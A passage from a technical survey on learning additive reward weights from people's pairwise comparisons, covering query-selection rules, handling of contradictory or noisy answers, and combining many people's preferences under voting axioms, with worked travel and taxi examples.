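The last row also shows a weakness in the other two scores. To an exact learner, 1 minute against 1 dollar and 100 minutes against 100 dollars are the same question. Under the Bradley–Terry model, scaling up both amounts makes mistakes less likely, so a learner that maximises information gain will scale them up as far as it can. But a traveller may value a minute differently when the choice involves a hundred of them, and the learner would then learn little about ordinary journeys from their answer. A designer who lets the learner invent options therefore needs to limit the size of those options.

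### Asking about costly mistakes

Information gain counts any reduction in uncertainty about the weights, even when that uncertainty doesn't affect what the agent does. An earlier rule from Wilde and colleagues chose questions to eliminate as many equivalence regions as possible with each answer, which can be slow when every available question rules out only a few. Their later rule chooses pairs of paths where picking the wrong one would lose a lot of reward.

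If path P is the best one under weights w_P, its regret under other weights w_Q is

r(w_P, w_Q) = cost of P under w_Q ÷ cost of the best path under w_Q.

A value of 1.5 means that, under the weights w_Q, path P has a cost 50% higher than the lowest possible. The learner adds r(w_P, w_Q) to r(w_Q, w_P), multiplies the sum by the probabilities of the two weight vectors, and asks about the pair of paths with the highest result. Both paths are optimal for some plausible user, so the question is always about behaviour the robot might adopt. They also differ noticeably in cost, which should make them easy to tell apart.

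Because the rule uses a ratio of costs, multiplying all the weights by the same number has no effect. But the ratio depends on any cost the paths share. If one path costs 2 and the best one costs 1, the regret is 2. If both must start with the same stretch of road costing 8, the regret falls to 10/9, although the difference in cost is still 1. The search is also a non-convex problem, so Wilde and colleagues sample a set of weights, compute the best path for each, and compare those paths.

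In their simulations, this rule learned faster than competing methods and produced questions that were easier to answer. The learner assumed that users err equally often on every question, but the simulated users erred more often when the paths were similar, so the rule seems to tolerate at least this mismatch.

### Tests with simulated and real users

Bıyık and colleagues compared information gain with volume removal on four simulated tasks: an abstract system with six state variables, driving on a highway, tossing an object into a basket, and reaching past an obstacle with a robot arm. They generated 500,000 random questions for each task and used each rule to choose from them. In 100 runs per setting with randomly drawn rewards, the learned weights aligned with the true ones faster under information gain on all four tasks. The simulated users also gave fewer wrong answers to the questions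 it selected, especially early on.

The 2019 paper found only slightly fewer wrong answers to questions chosen by information gain than to questions chosen at random. Random options usually differ enough to be easy to compare, so much of the reason information gain's questions are easier to answer is that they avoid the near-ties that volume removal tends to select. The simulated users also followed the same noise model that the learner used to score its questions, which favours information gain.

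The results with people are therefore more convincing. Fifteen participants did the driving and tossing tasks, and 12 answered questions about a real robot arm. Each received 30 questions per task, 15 from each rule in random order, without knowing which rule each question came from. They rated the information-gain questions as easier in all three tasks (p < 0.005). They more often reported that they couldn't tell the options apart with volume removal, and the difference was significant for driving (p < 0.05) and tossing (p < 0.005).

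At the end of those two tasks, participants watched one trajectory optimised for each set of learned weights. They significantly preferred the trajectory for the weights learned using information gain (p < 0.05). This is the most useful result because it concerns the behaviour that the answers produced. However, the samples were small, and participants had ranked the features beforehand to encourage consistency. People who hadn't done so might have given less consistent answers.

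Bıyık and colleagues cite later research suggesting that easy questions may also mislead people into thinking the robot hasn't learned something it has already learned.

### "About equal" and graded answers

Some near-ties are unavoidable, and a respondent who must choose will then answer almost at random. Bıyık and colleagues therefore also let respondents call two options "about equal". Their model adds a parameter δ for the smallest difference that a person can notice:

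P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(δ − w·Δ))

P(B) = 1 / (1 + exp(δ + w·Δ))

P(about equal) = (exp(2δ) − 1) × P(A) × P(B)

With δ = 1, a respondent calls two identical options about equal 46% of the time and picks each of them 27% of the time. If one option's reward is higher by 3, the chance of "about equal" falls to 10%. An "about equal" answer in this model only makes large reward differences less probable, whereas the exact learner treats a tie as an equation.

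In the simulations, the "about equal" option reduced the number of wrong answers. It helped volume removal the most, because a pair of identical options no longer receives the best score, but information gain still performed better. The "about equal" answers were also informative, since learning slowed on three of the four tasks when Bıyık and colleagues discarded them. The option still helped when the learner had to estimate δ along with the weights.

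Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues proposed a slider for graded answers, which can also suggest how far the weights are from the border.

### Waiting, batches and when to stop

Choosing a good question takes time. In a separate user study, Bıyık and colleagues' robot needed about 45 seconds to generate each question with volume removal, and several participants complained about the wait. Finding the best whole sequence of questions is NP-hard, meaning no known method solves it efficiently in general, so learners usually choose only the best next question.

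In *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences*, Bıyık, Anari and Sadigh (2024) reduce the delay by generating several questions at once. The learner updates its belief once per batch, and several people with similar preferences can answer at the same time. But later questions in a batch can't use earlier answers. When the unknown is a single exchange rate, seven exact answers can distinguish 128 ranges if the learner asks the questions one at a time, but only eight if it asks them all together.

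The highest-scoring questions may all test nearly the same trade-off, so they don't necessarily make a good batch. Bıyık and colleagues select batches with a determinantal point process, a model that assigns higher probability to sets whose members differ. They adapt it to favour informative questions as well.

A few demonstrations can also reduce the number of comparisons needed, by narrowing the belief about the weights before the first question. In simulations by Bıyık and colleagues, one demonstration followed by 10 comparisons worked as well as 30 comparisons alone in driving, 35 in landing a spacecraft and 20 in moving a robot arm. However, the demonstrations came from an optimiser that knew the true reward, so they were better than people could give. With the robot arm, three demonstrations gave worse results than one.

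To decide when to stop, Bıyık and colleagues subtract a penalty from each question's information gain and end the session when no question's gain exceeds its penalty. The penalty can represent the respondent's time or how hard the question is to interpret. In one version, they favour questions in which one feature differs much more than the others. These are easier to answer, but if only one feature differs, an exact learner that already knows the sign of every weight learns nothing about exchange rates from the answer.

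The 2020 paper proves that this stopping rule is optimal, but the proof assumes that an extra question is worth no more, on average, after other answers than it is now. This holds for questions fixed in advance. It can fail for an adaptive learner, because a question that isn't worth asking by itself may have an answer that shows what to ask next. The 2019 paper used a similar argument to claim that picking the most informative question each time is nearly optimal, and the 2020 paper withdraws that claim for this reason. In simulations with 100 users per task, the rule still gave a nearly optimal balance of information and cost.

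### Invented options and real trajectories

Bisection and centre cuts need a particular difference vector, which the available trajectories may not provide. Ge and colleagues, like Shi and Knox, solve this by inventing the options to compare. A learner that can set the features freely can place the border anywhere without a simulator.

Ge and colleagues consider two objections. The first is that people may not be able to interpret artificial options. They reply that researchers have generated useful artificial examples for text classification, but acknowledge that practical use may require further tricks. This evidence is indirect, since judging an artificial sentence is different from choosing between two lists of outcomes. The second is that weights learned without reference to any real set of options may be of little use in practice. This matters less if the reward is additive, because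 accurate weights then apply to every pair. If it is only approximately additive, the answers are most reliable for options like the ones the respondent compared.

Describing options only by their feature values can also cause a practical problem. A traveller can compare "10 minutes faster" with "8 dollars cheaper" without seeing either journey. But a person judging a robot arm usually watches it move, and values such as average height and average distance from an obstacle don't specify a motion to show them. The EARS experiments had no human respondents, so they don't show whether people can judge options described this way.

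Shi and Knox suggest making invented options easier to judge by rounding the numbers, choosing differences of a meaningful size, and moving both options closer to situations the respondent knows. An additive learner can move both options freely because whatever they share cancels. Rounding, however, shifts the border. Offering $8 instead of $8.04 hardly moves it while a minute could be worth anything from $0.50 to $2, but once the region is very small, the same rounding could move the border outside it. One of the two possible answers would then contradict the earlier ones, so the method could no longer guarantee that the answers never conflict.

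Using real trajectories ensures that every option is possible, but it limits which trade-offs the learner can test. If the toll road is both the fastest and the most comfortable route on a map, there may be no pair of good routes where the traveller must give up comfort to save time. Picking from a large pool helps only if the pool contains pairs that involve the trade-off the learner needs to test.

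A learner or designer can get around this by changing the situation in which the trajectories occur. Bıyık, Anari and Sadigh let the learner choose the starting state of each question as well as the two sequences of actions. Both trajectories in a question begin from the same state so that they are comparable, but the state can differ between questions. In driving, a nearby car could force a choice between speed and distance that would not arise on an empty road. Larian and colleagues' 2026 work on teaching rewards through multiple environments allows more questions, because a trade-off that is missing from one environment may be easy to pose in another. The options remain physically possible, and the respondent can watch them. However, someone has to build or simulate the environments, which invented feature totals were meant to avoid.

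## What to do when answers contradict each other

Suppose the traveller answers a fourth question and prefers 4 minutes to 5 comfort points. The difference vector is (4, 0, −5) and the constraint is 4w₁ ≥ 5w₃, so a comfort point is worth at most 0.8 minutes. But the third answer implied that a comfort point is worth at least a minute, so a feasibility program that includes all four answers has no solution.

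### Proving that no weights fit

We can show this without a solver, by adding the third and fourth constraints:

(4w₃ − 4w₁) + (4w₁ − 5w₃) ≥ 0, or −w₃ ≥ 0.

Weights can't be negative, so w₃ must be 0. The third answer then forces w₁ to be 0 as well. The only weights left are (0, 1, 0), which describe a traveller who cares only about money. The first answer was 10 minutes over 5 dollars, which rules out these weights. The contradiction therefore comes from the first, third and fourth answers, not the second.

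The same proof fits into a single sum. In lowest terms, take the first answer once, the third 19 times and the fourth 4 times:

1 × (2, −1, 0) + 19 × (−1, 0, 1) + 4 × (4, 0, −5) = (−1, −1, −1)

If some weights satisfied all the answers, this sum would have a reward of at least zero. But its reward is −1 when the weights add up to 1. A traveller who made all these exchanges would give up a minute, a dollar and a comfort point and get nothing in return.

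Farkas' lemma, named after the Hungarian mathematician Gyula Farkas, guarantees that such a sum always exists. In the form that applies here, exactly one of two things is true:

- some non-negative weights that sum to 1 satisfy w·Δᵢ ≥ 0 for every answer i, or
- some non-negative multipliers yᵢ make y₁Δ₁ + y₂Δ₂ + … negative in every feature.

When a solver finds no solution, it can return the multipliers, and only the answers with positive multipliers contribute to the contradiction. If the reward has m features, the designer can always narrow the contradiction to at most m answers, even after collecting hundreds. This follows from Helly's theorem, a result about intersecting convex sets.

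Tracing a contradiction to specific answers makes it practical to go back to the respondent. *Using a Segmenting Description approach in Multiple Criteria Decision Aiding* (2019) works through a case in which no set of weights fits a decision maker's ranking of reference options. The method traces the problem to two comparisons, one tie and one preference, which can't both hold unless a weight is negative. The decision maker then removes one option from the ranking, which also removes the preference.

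The multipliers don't show which answer is wrong. Withdrawing any one of the traveller's three answers would restore a solution, although without the first, the only solution puts all the weight on money. A respondent who stands by all three answers may not be judging by a weighted sum.

### Allowing some slack

If the respondent isn't available, the designer can let the program violate some answers at a cost. Each answer gets a slack sᵢ, the amount by which the weights may fall short of it:

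minimise s₁ + s₂ + s₃ + …, subject to w·Δᵢ + sᵢ ≥ 0 and sᵢ ≥ 0 for every answer i, w₁ + w₂ + w₃ = 1 and no negative weights.

Srinivasan and Shocker (1973), in *Linear Programming Techniques for Multidimensional Analysis of Preferences*, introduced a method, later known as LINMAP, that uses a linear program to minimise "poorness of fit" to paired comparisons. They assumed that each person has an ideal point and prefers whichever option is closer to it, so the program estimates the ideal point along with the weights. In their computational tests, the method performed satisfactorily even when about 20% of the comparisons were wrong. *Estimation of Attribute Weights from Preference Comparisons* later extended it to a program called LINPAC, which also uses answers about which of two preferences is stronger.

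In the travel example, the least total slack is 4/19, or about 0.21, at the weights (5/19, 10/19, 4/19). These weights only just satisfy the first and fourth answers, and they violate the third by 4/19. The multipliers from the proof show that no weights do better. When the multipliers are scaled so that the largest is 1, and each difference vector for the questions as asked is multiplied by its multiplier, the results add up to −4/19 in every feature. Because no multiplier exceeds 1, the slacks must add up to at least 4/19.

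Before the fourth answer, the rules that pick a central point gave comfort a weight between 0.41 and 0.44. The fourth answer cuts it to 0.21, which is a serious error if the traveller's true weights are (0.3, 0.3, 0.4). With those weights, the 5 comfort points in the fourth question are worth 2.0 and the 4 minutes only 1.2, so the fourth answer was the mistake. The program has chosen weights that fit this answer and contradict a correct one.

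The decision was close. Giving up the fourth answer instead would have meant a violation of 0.25, at the weights (1/4, 1/2, 1/4). If the third question had compared 5 comfort points with 5 minutes, which places the same constraint on the weights, giving up its answer would have meant a violation of 5/19, or 0.26, and the program would have given up the fourth answer.

Both solutions also put at least half of the total weight on money, although neither of the conflicting answers about minutes and comfort involves money. The program reduces the conflict by lowering the weights on time and comfort until the first answer prevents any further reduction. This shift toward money depends on how the designer fixes the scale. If a comfort point always has a weight of 1, the total slack is 1 for any value of a minute between 1 and 1.25 comfort points, and the program does not favor either answer.

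A designer could avoid these effects of scale by minimising the number of violated answers instead of their total slack, but that minimisation is NP-hard in general and leaves a tie in this example.

Another option is to relax all answers by the same slack. *Optimization-Based and Machine-Learning Methods for Conjoint Analysis*, by Toubia, Evgeniou and Hauser, describes how polyhedral methods handle an empty region by finding the smallest common slack that makes it non-empty, then taking the analytic centre of the resulting region. The largest-margin program finds the same slack without modification, because its margin t can be negative. With the traveller's four answers, t is −0.11 and the weights are (0.251, 0.525, 0.223). These weights violate three answers by a small amount each, including the first, since a minute is now worth only $0.48.

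The soft-margin classifier, or support vector machine, adds a required margin to the slack program. As Toubia and colleagues explain, its version for preference data minimises

(1/λ) × (sum of max(0, 1 − w·Δᵢ) over all answers) + ‖w‖².

An answer adds no loss only if the weights satisfy it by at least 1. The second term penalises large weights and replaces a normalisation. λ determines how much a violated answer counts relative to that penalty. A designer can choose λ by cross-validation, which means fitting the weights to some of the answers and checking how well they predict the rest.

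Evgeniou, Boussios and Zacharia (2005), in *Generalized Robust Conjoint Estimation*, tested this approach on standard simulated data. It handled noise significantly better than logistic regression and the polyhedral methods.

### What the contradiction does to a noisy learner

A learner with an error model doesn't need a separate procedure for contradictions. Among the three hypotheses used earlier, only (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) agrees with the fourth answer. With β = 1, that answer raises the hypothesis's probability from 0.31 to 0.59 and lowers the probability of (0.25, 0.3, 0.45) from 0.55 to 0.32.

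| Rule | Weights after three answers | Weights after four | Value of a minute after four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least total slack | anywhere in the feasible region | (0.263, 0.526, 0.211) | $0.50 |
| Largest margin, answers as asked | (0.241, 0.335, 0.424) | (0.251, 0.525, 0.223) | $0.48 |
| Maximum likelihood, β = 1 | (0.286, 0.329, 0.385) | (0.385, 0.397, 0.218) | $0.97 |
| Mean of the three hypotheses, β = 1 | (0.31, 0.34, 0.35) | (0.38, 0.33, 0.29) | $1.17 |

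The mean reduces the comfort weight the least, from 0.35 to 0.29, but the comparison favors it because none of the three hypotheses gives comfort a weight below 0.2. Maximum likelihood, which can choose any point in the triangle, reduces the weight almost as much as the slack program does. So an error model alone gives little protection when there are only four answers and one of them is wrong.

The largest-margin rule lowers the estimated dollar value of a minute from $0.72 to $0.48, while maximum likelihood raises it from $0.87 to $0.97. The correct value for the traveller with true weights of (0.3, 0.3, 0.4) is $1.00.

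The slack program is also a limiting case of maximum likelihood. For a respondent with a high β, the negative logarithm of an answer's probability, divided by β, is close to zero if the weights satisfy the answer and close to the answer's slack if they don't. Minimising total slack therefore amounts to assuming that the respondent is very consistent and makes mistakes only on close calls.

### Learning from one answer at a time

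A learner can also adjust its weights after each answer, without solving a program over all of them. It adds some multiple of the difference vector to the current weights, which moves them towards agreement with the answer. The rules differ in how large that multiple is. If the learning rate is η and the current margin is m = w·Δ, the update is

new w = w + η × step × Δ.

The table shows the step for three of the traveller's answers. The current weights satisfy the first by a wide margin, satisfy the second by a small one and contradict the third.

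| Rule | Cost of one answer | Step at m = 3.5 | Step at m = 0.8 | Step at m = −1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptron | max(0, −m) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Hinge | max(0, 1 − m) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Logistic | log(1 + exp(−m)) | 0.03 | 0.31 | 0.78 |
| Update after every answer | −m | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The perceptron, one of the oldest learning algorithms, changes the weights only after a mistake. Its loss for one answer equals the slack. The hinge rule also changes the weights after answers that they satisfy by less than 1, and a full soft-margin update shrinks all the weights slightly at each step. The logistic rule is the maximum likelihood update for the Bradley–Terry model with β = 1.

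If the answers contradict each other, any weights violate at least one of them, so the perceptron's weights keep changing for as long as it cycles through the same four answers. The usual remedies are to reduce the learning rate over time or to average the weights from many steps.

In *Preference Elicitation for Step-Wise Explanations in Logic Puzzles*, Foschini, Defresne and colleagues (2025) use the method in the last row of the table. They wanted a computer to explain how to solve Sudokus and logic-grid puzzles one step at a time, in the way a particular person finds easiest to follow. Each explanation has features such as how many filled-in cells it refers to and how many row, column or block rules it uses. The person chooses between two explanations, and the learner adjusts the weights after every choice, even one it had already predicted. Foschini and colleagues preferred this to polyhedral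 methods, which assume error-free answers, and to Bayesian methods, which take too much computation.

Under this rule, the weights are the starting weights plus η times the sum of all the difference vectors so far. Contradictory answers mostly cancel. For example, the traveller's third and fourth answers together change the weights by only (0, 0, −η). A single mistake moves the weights by at most one step. However, repeated easy answers keep pushing the weights in the same direction long after the learner could have predicted them, so the learned weights depend heavily on the choice of questions.

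The researchers therefore changed the questions. They required each explanation in a pair to be better than the other on at least one feature, so that the answer wasn't obvious. To keep features with large values from dominating the updates, they divided each feature by its larger value in the current pair. Their method, MACHOP, also favours pairs that differ on features that seem important or that earlier questions rarely tested.

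In simulations with 100 questions, the simulated users gave the wrong answer 10% of the time, however different the explanations were. Relative regret is how much worse the learned explanations were than the best ones, judged by the simulated user's true weights. With MACHOP, it averaged 0.4 on Sudokus and 0.9 on logic-grid puzzles, compared with 2.0 and 3.8 with the standard method.

Thirty people then tested both methods on Sudokus by choosing between learned explanations and the shortest available ones. After 30 questions, they chose MACHOP's explanations 70.7% of the time and the standard method's 44.8%. After 50, the figures were 72.6% and 38.8%, so the extra answers didn't help the standard method. Since both methods update the weights in the same way, the difference comes from the questions and the scaling of the features. The study didn't compare the update with a slack program or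 logistic regression, so it shows that this simple rule can tolerate mistakes, but not that it tolerates them better than those methods do.

### A region that never becomes empty

Shi and Knox ask only about contested pairs, so the answers they collect never contradict each other. They describe this as never asking the same question twice.

Repeating a question is one of the few ways to discover a mistake. If 5% of answers are wrong, the probability that 30 answers are all correct is 0.95³⁰, or 21%. In the other 79% of cases, at least one wrong answer has excluded the true weights from the final region, yet the answers still look consistent.

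Marketing researchers had already encountered this problem. Toubia, Hauser and Garcia (2007), in *Probabilistic Polyhedral Methods for Adaptive Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis*, examine an earlier polyhedral method that also chose its questions so that the region never became empty. They show that after one wrong answer, the estimate can never converge to the true weights and can at best approach the border that the wrong answer created. In simulations, the earlier method was more accurate than the alternatives when respondents made few errors, but not when they made many. *Ellipsoidal Methods for Adaptive Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis* also reports that the polyhedral method deteriorates at high error rates.

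Early mistakes cause the largest errors. Suppose a minute is worth $1 to a traveller, and the learner starts with a range of $0.50 to $2. It first asks whether a minute is worth more than $1.25, and the traveller mistakenly says yes. After ten correct answers, the learner has narrowed the value to within a tenth of a cent of $1.25. If the traveller had made the mistake on the fifth question instead, the remaining range would have been less than 10 cents wide, so the error would have been less than 10 cents.

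After the mistake, though, every correct answer in this example points to a lower value. If the true value were equally likely to be anywhere in the remaining range, ten answers in a row would all point lower only about once in a thousand times. A designer could watch for such runs, but they are harder to recognise with several features, because the questions cut the region in different directions. A more reliable check is to reserve a few questions for pairs whose answers are already implied by earlier ones, especially pairs close to the boundary set by an early answer. If the earlier answers are right, these questions give an exact learner no new information, so the designer has to give up some learning to find mistakes.

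Toubia and colleagues keep several regions of possible weights at once. They assume that the respondent picks the better option with a fixed probability, however much the options differ. Suppose that probability is 95% and a question divides the region in half. The learner then treats the answer as completely reliable with 90% probability and as pure chance with 10%. Because the answer might be pure chance, the learner also keeps the undivided region, so a mistaken answer doesn't rule out the true weights.

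With several answers, each set of answers that the learner might trust defines a region of possible weights. The estimate is a weighted mixture of the regions' analytic centres. The method keeps the geometry of exact constraints, but the number of regions can double with each answer, so a full mixture is practical only for short questionnaires. In simulations, it improved on the earlier method in the high-error cases where that method had been weak. A field experiment with more than 2,200 wine consumers in the United States, Australia and New Zealand also gave promising results. *Eliciting Consumer Preferences Using Robust Adaptive Choice Questionnaires* reports that a different error-tolerant method outperformed existing questionnaires in most cases in simulations and in an online experiment with 500 participants.

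These results count against using a conflict-free region by itself with human respondents.

### Repeating a question and taking the majority

The simplest way to make exact methods safer is to ask each question several times and use the majority answer. This works well against occasional slips. If each answer is wrong 5% of the time, independently of the others, the majority of three is wrong only 0.7% of the time. For 30 questions, the probability of getting every one right rises from 21% with single answers to 80% with three answers per question (90 in total) and 97% with five (150 in total).

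Near-ties are much more expensive. Ge and colleagues add repetition to their bisection method. If the vote on a question is clear, the algorithm keeps the half of the region that the majority favours. If it is too close to call, the algorithm concludes that the border already passes near the true weights and stops searching in that direction. Ge and colleagues prove that the number of answers needed to come within ε of the true weights, with probability at least 1 − δ, grows in proportion to

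log(1/δ) / (p₀ − 1/2)², where p₀ = F(ε/√(m − 1)).

Here m is the number of features, and F(x) is the probability that the respondent picks the better option when its reward is higher by x. The closer p₀ is to 1/2, the more repetitions the learner needs to tell a real preference from a coin toss.

For three features, an accuracy of 0.01 and a Bradley–Terry respondent with β = 1, p₀ is only 0.5018, so the factor 1/(p₀ − 1/2)² is about 320,000. With the constants in the proof and δ = 5%, the learner would have to ask each of 14 questions about 7 million times. A less cautious analysis would reduce this upper bound, but there would still be more questions than a person could answer.

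For the Bradley–Terry model, the factor is close to 16(m − 1)/ε² when ε is small, so an estimate ten times as accurate needs about a hundred times as many answers. The proof of a corollary for this model gives a smaller rate, proportional to √m/ε (about 170 in this example), but that rate doesn't follow from the theorem. The correct factor is still polynomial, as the corollary claims, but it gives repetition no advantage in ε over the maximum likelihood bound of Zhu and colleagues when the pairs are well spread out.

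The number is so large partly because Ge and colleagues scale every feature to lie between 0 and 1. The reward difference between two options therefore cannot exceed 1. With β = 1, a respondent comparing the best possible option with the worst would still choose the worst 27% of the time.

Larger differences between the options reduce the factor, because they make mistakes rarer without moving the border. If the learner multiplies a difference vector by 100, p₀ at the same distance from the border rises from 0.5018 to 0.67, and the factor falls from 320,000 to about 35. In the travel example, a traveller with weights of (0.3, 0.3, 0.4) and β = 1 correctly chooses 4 comfort points over 4 minutes 60% of the time, and 40 comfort points over 40 minutes 98% of the time.

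This doesn't address slips that are just as likely when more is at stake, and it assumes that the traveller values each minute equally, whether there are 4 or 40.

The repeated answers must also be independent, and they aren't if the traveller remembers the question. The designer can disguise a repeat by adding the same amounts to both options, for example by offering the choice between 4 minutes and 4 comfort points first in a short trip and then in a long one. The two questions are identical under an additive reward. But if the traveller consistently gives one answer for short trips and another for long ones, a majority vote would hide a real difference in preference.

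## Combining comparisons from many people

Two travellers can each be consistent and still contradict one another. Suppose one has weights of (0.3, 0.3, 0.4) and would rather save 10 minutes than 5 dollars, while the other has weights of (0.1, 0.6, 0.3) and would rather save the 5 dollars. If a learner pools their answers as though they came from one person, both answers fit only if a minute is worth exactly $0.50, which is also the maximum likelihood estimate. But a minute is worth $1 to the first traveller and about $0.17 to the second. The estimate of $0.50 comes from the amounts in the question. If the learner had asked about 8 dollars instead of 5, both travellers would have made the same choices, and it would have concluded that a minute was worth $0.80.

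An error model would wrongly attribute disagreement between people to carelessness. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) therefore treats the problem as an election. Each person ranks the options by their own weighted sum, and the learner has to combine these rankings into a single ranking that a weighted sum can also produce.

### Unanimity and majority

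Ge and colleagues take two requirements from voting theory. The first, unanimity (also called Pareto optimality), requires A's learned reward to be higher than B's if everyone prefers A to B. The second, pairwise majority consistency, applies when some ranking orders every pair the way a majority does and some weights can produce that ranking. The learned reward must then produce it too.

The second requirement has these conditions because majority preferences can be inconsistent with one another. Suppose three travellers are choosing among three routes, and one cares only about time, another only about money and the third only about comfort.

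| Route | Minutes saved | Dollars saved | Comfort points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tunnel | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Bridge | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Ferry | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Two of the three people prefer the tunnel to the bridge, two prefer the bridge to the ferry, and two prefer the ferry to the tunnel. No reward, additive or not, can match all three majority preferences.

A weighted sum may be unable to match the majority's choices even when those choices contain no cycle. Suppose two of the same three travellers would choose a minute and a dollar over 10 comfort points, two would choose a minute and a comfort point over 10 dollars, and two would choose a dollar and a comfort point over 10 minutes. Each comparison involves a separate pair of options, so the three need not form a cycle. But someone who made all three exchanges would lose 8 minutes, 8 dollars and 8 comfort points, so no set of non-negative weights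 agrees with all three majorities.

Unanimity is easier to satisfy. If everyone judges by a weighted sum, any one person's weights satisfy every unanimous preference. Any average of people's weights does too, because the weights that satisfy a set of preferences form a convex region. A learner given everyone's weights could average them and never violate a unanimous preference, even on pairs that nobody had compared.

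### How a pooled fit breaks both requirements

Most learners instead fit one set of weights to all the answers by minimising a loss. Ge and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of convex losses including the Bradley–Terry and hinge losses, this can violate both requirements even when the learner has everyone's complete ranking.

The proof starts with three options, which we can think of as taxi rides. The first feature is how much the driver talks and the second is comfort. Ride A has values of (2, 1), ride B (1, 1) and ride C (0, 0). Two-thirds of passengers have weights of (0.5, 2) and rank the rides A, B, C. The rest only want a quiet driver, so they have weights of (−1, 0) and rank the rides C, B, A.

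When people split two to one on a pair, the Bradley–Terry model with β = 1 fits best if the rewards differ by log 2, about 0.69. The three differences can't all be 0.69, because the difference between A and C is the sum of the other two. The best fit is 0.47 between A and B, 0.47 between B and C, and 0.94 between A and C. A and B differ only in talking, so talking gets a weight of 0.47. B has one more unit each of talking and comfort than C, but talking already accounts for the whole difference of 0.47. Comfort therefore gets a weight of zero, even though two-thirds of passengers care about it four times as much as about talking.

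Now add a near-copy of each ride. A′ and B′ have 0.01 less talking than the originals. C′ has 0.01 less talking than C and 0.005 more comfort. Every passenger prefers C′ to C, the larger group for the comfort and the smaller group for the quiet. But C and C′ are so similar that this comparison hardly affects the fit. The weights stay near (0.46, 0.01), which ranks C above C′ and breaks unanimity. It also breaks majority consistency, since the larger group's ranking is the majority ranking and a weighted sum can produce it. (The published proof gives that group weights of (1, 1), which would rank C above C′. Weights of (0.5, 2) correct this.)

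Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, attribute the failure to the limit that disagreement places on the size of the weights. When people disagree about a pair, a large difference in reward adds to the loss whichever option it favours, so the fit keeps the weights small. Frequent comparisons and comparisons between very different options then have the most influence on how the fit sets these small weights.

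More flexible rewards don't necessarily help. Hollender and Kraiczy show that polynomials of any fixed degree can still violate both requirements, and that small neural networks can violate unanimity. The Bradley–Terry model respects unanimity if it can give each option any reward, regardless of its features, according to earlier work that Ge and colleagues cite, but such a reward couldn't score a new option.

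Hollender and Kraiczy prove, under some further assumptions, that a pooled linear fit respects unanimity if the comparisons are chosen so that their difference vectors all have the same length and point equally often in every direction. For the Bradley–Terry model, this is because the fitted weights then point in the same direction as the average of everyone's weights after each person's are scaled to length one. A learner that generates its own options could produce comparisons that come close to meeting this condition. Even when the condition is met, the fit can still violate majority consistency.

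### Filling a ranking one place at a time

A simple way to satisfy majority consistency is to count each pair once, in favour of the side that won the vote. But Ge and colleagues prove that if the reward has to be a weighted sum, no method that uses only the winner of each vote can always respect unanimity. When no weights can produce the majority ranking, such a method has to reverse some majority preference, and it may reverse a unanimous one because the vote margins aren't part of its input.

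Their own method, leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality, gives each option a Copeland score, which is the number of other options it beats in a majority vote. It then fills the ranking from the top:

1. Take the unplaced option with the highest score.
2. Use a linear program to check whether any weights put it in the next place, keep the places already filled and respect every unanimous preference.
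3. If such weights exist, place the option there. Otherwise, try the one with the next-highest score.

The linear program requires w·Δ ≥ 1 for every preference it must satisfy. With m options, the method solves at most on the order of m² of these programs. In the taxi example, A beats five other rides, A′ four, B three, B′ two, C′ one and C none. Every check succeeds, and the method returns the larger group's ranking.

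This satisfies both requirements, but the smaller group would have no influence on the result even if it made up 49% of passengers. The method also doesn't estimate an exchange rate, because it produces a ranking and accepts any weights that fit that ranking. It violates separability as well, because two groups that would each get the same ranking separately may get a different one when combined.

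The method also needs everyone's ranking to come from a weighted sum. Otherwise, there may be no weights that respect all the unanimous preferences, in which case the method can't fill even the first place. In a large group, unanimity offers little protection, because a single dissenting answer removes a pair from the list. Hollender and Kraiczy consider the unanimity requirement more relevant when the "voters" are a few principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, by which someone judges a language model's responses.

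### A slack for every option

Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, drop the assumption that people judge by weighted sums. They start with three options described by a single feature, which is 0 for A, 1 for B and 2 for C. A positive weight gives the ranking C, B, A, and a negative weight gives A, B, C. No weight produces the other four of the six possible rankings, including those that put B first.

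They therefore add a separate slack s to the reward of each option. With a weight of 1 and a slack of 1.001 for B, the rewards are 0, 2.001 and 2, which gives the ranking B, C, A. Unlike the slack for a single respondent, which belonged to an answer, this slack belongs to an option and can be positive or negative. The program is

minimise |s_A| + |s_B| + |s_C| + …, subject to w·(φ(A) − φ(B)) + s_A − s_B ≥ η for every pair where the group prefers A to B, and every weight between −1 and 1.

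η is a small required margin, set to 0.00001 in the experiments, and the limit on the weights fixes the scale.

If the majority preferences contain a cycle, Nasipuri and colleagues first sort the options by how many others beat them, from fewest to most, and drop every majority preference that contradicts this order. This never removes a unanimous preference. If everyone prefers A to B, then A beats B and everything that B beats, so A has fewer defeats and comes before B. An option that beats all the others also stays at the top.

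The program always has a solution, and the reward with slack meets both requirements. But a small total slack doesn't mean that a weighted sum nearly fits. If everyone ranks the three options B, C, A, the program shrinks the weight to η/2 and gives B a slack of 1.5η. Even with every weight at zero, a total slack of at most about ηm²/4 is enough to produce any ranking of m options.

The more serious problem is that the slacks apply only to the options in the data. A new option has features but no slack, so it must be scored by the weighted sum alone, which may violate the requirements. Nasipuri and colleagues give an example in which one person ranks four options with feature values of −3, −2, −1 and 60. The program returns a negative weight, which puts four of the six pairs in the wrong order, although a positive weight would put only two in the wrong order.

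Their final version therefore adds a penalty, multiplied by a constant λ, for the amount by which the weighted sum alone falls short of the margin on each pair. This is the slack program for a single respondent, applied to a group's preferences. If there are no cycles, the method uses only the winner of each vote, so the negative result of Ge and colleagues applies, and in some cases the weights it returns will break unanimity.

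### Results on the deliberation data

Nasipuri and colleagues tested the program on data in which groups of five people ranked four statements that a language model had written about a topic. They sampled 500 groups and represented each of the 2,000 statements with 768 numbers from a text-embedding model. The Bradley–Terry weights reversed 17.51% of the group preferences, compared with 1.39% for the new program's weights.

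These figures measure how well the weights fit the preferences that produced them. The 500 groups supply at most 1,500 independent difference vectors, so 768 weights leave the program a lot of freedom. The advantage shrinks with fewer features:

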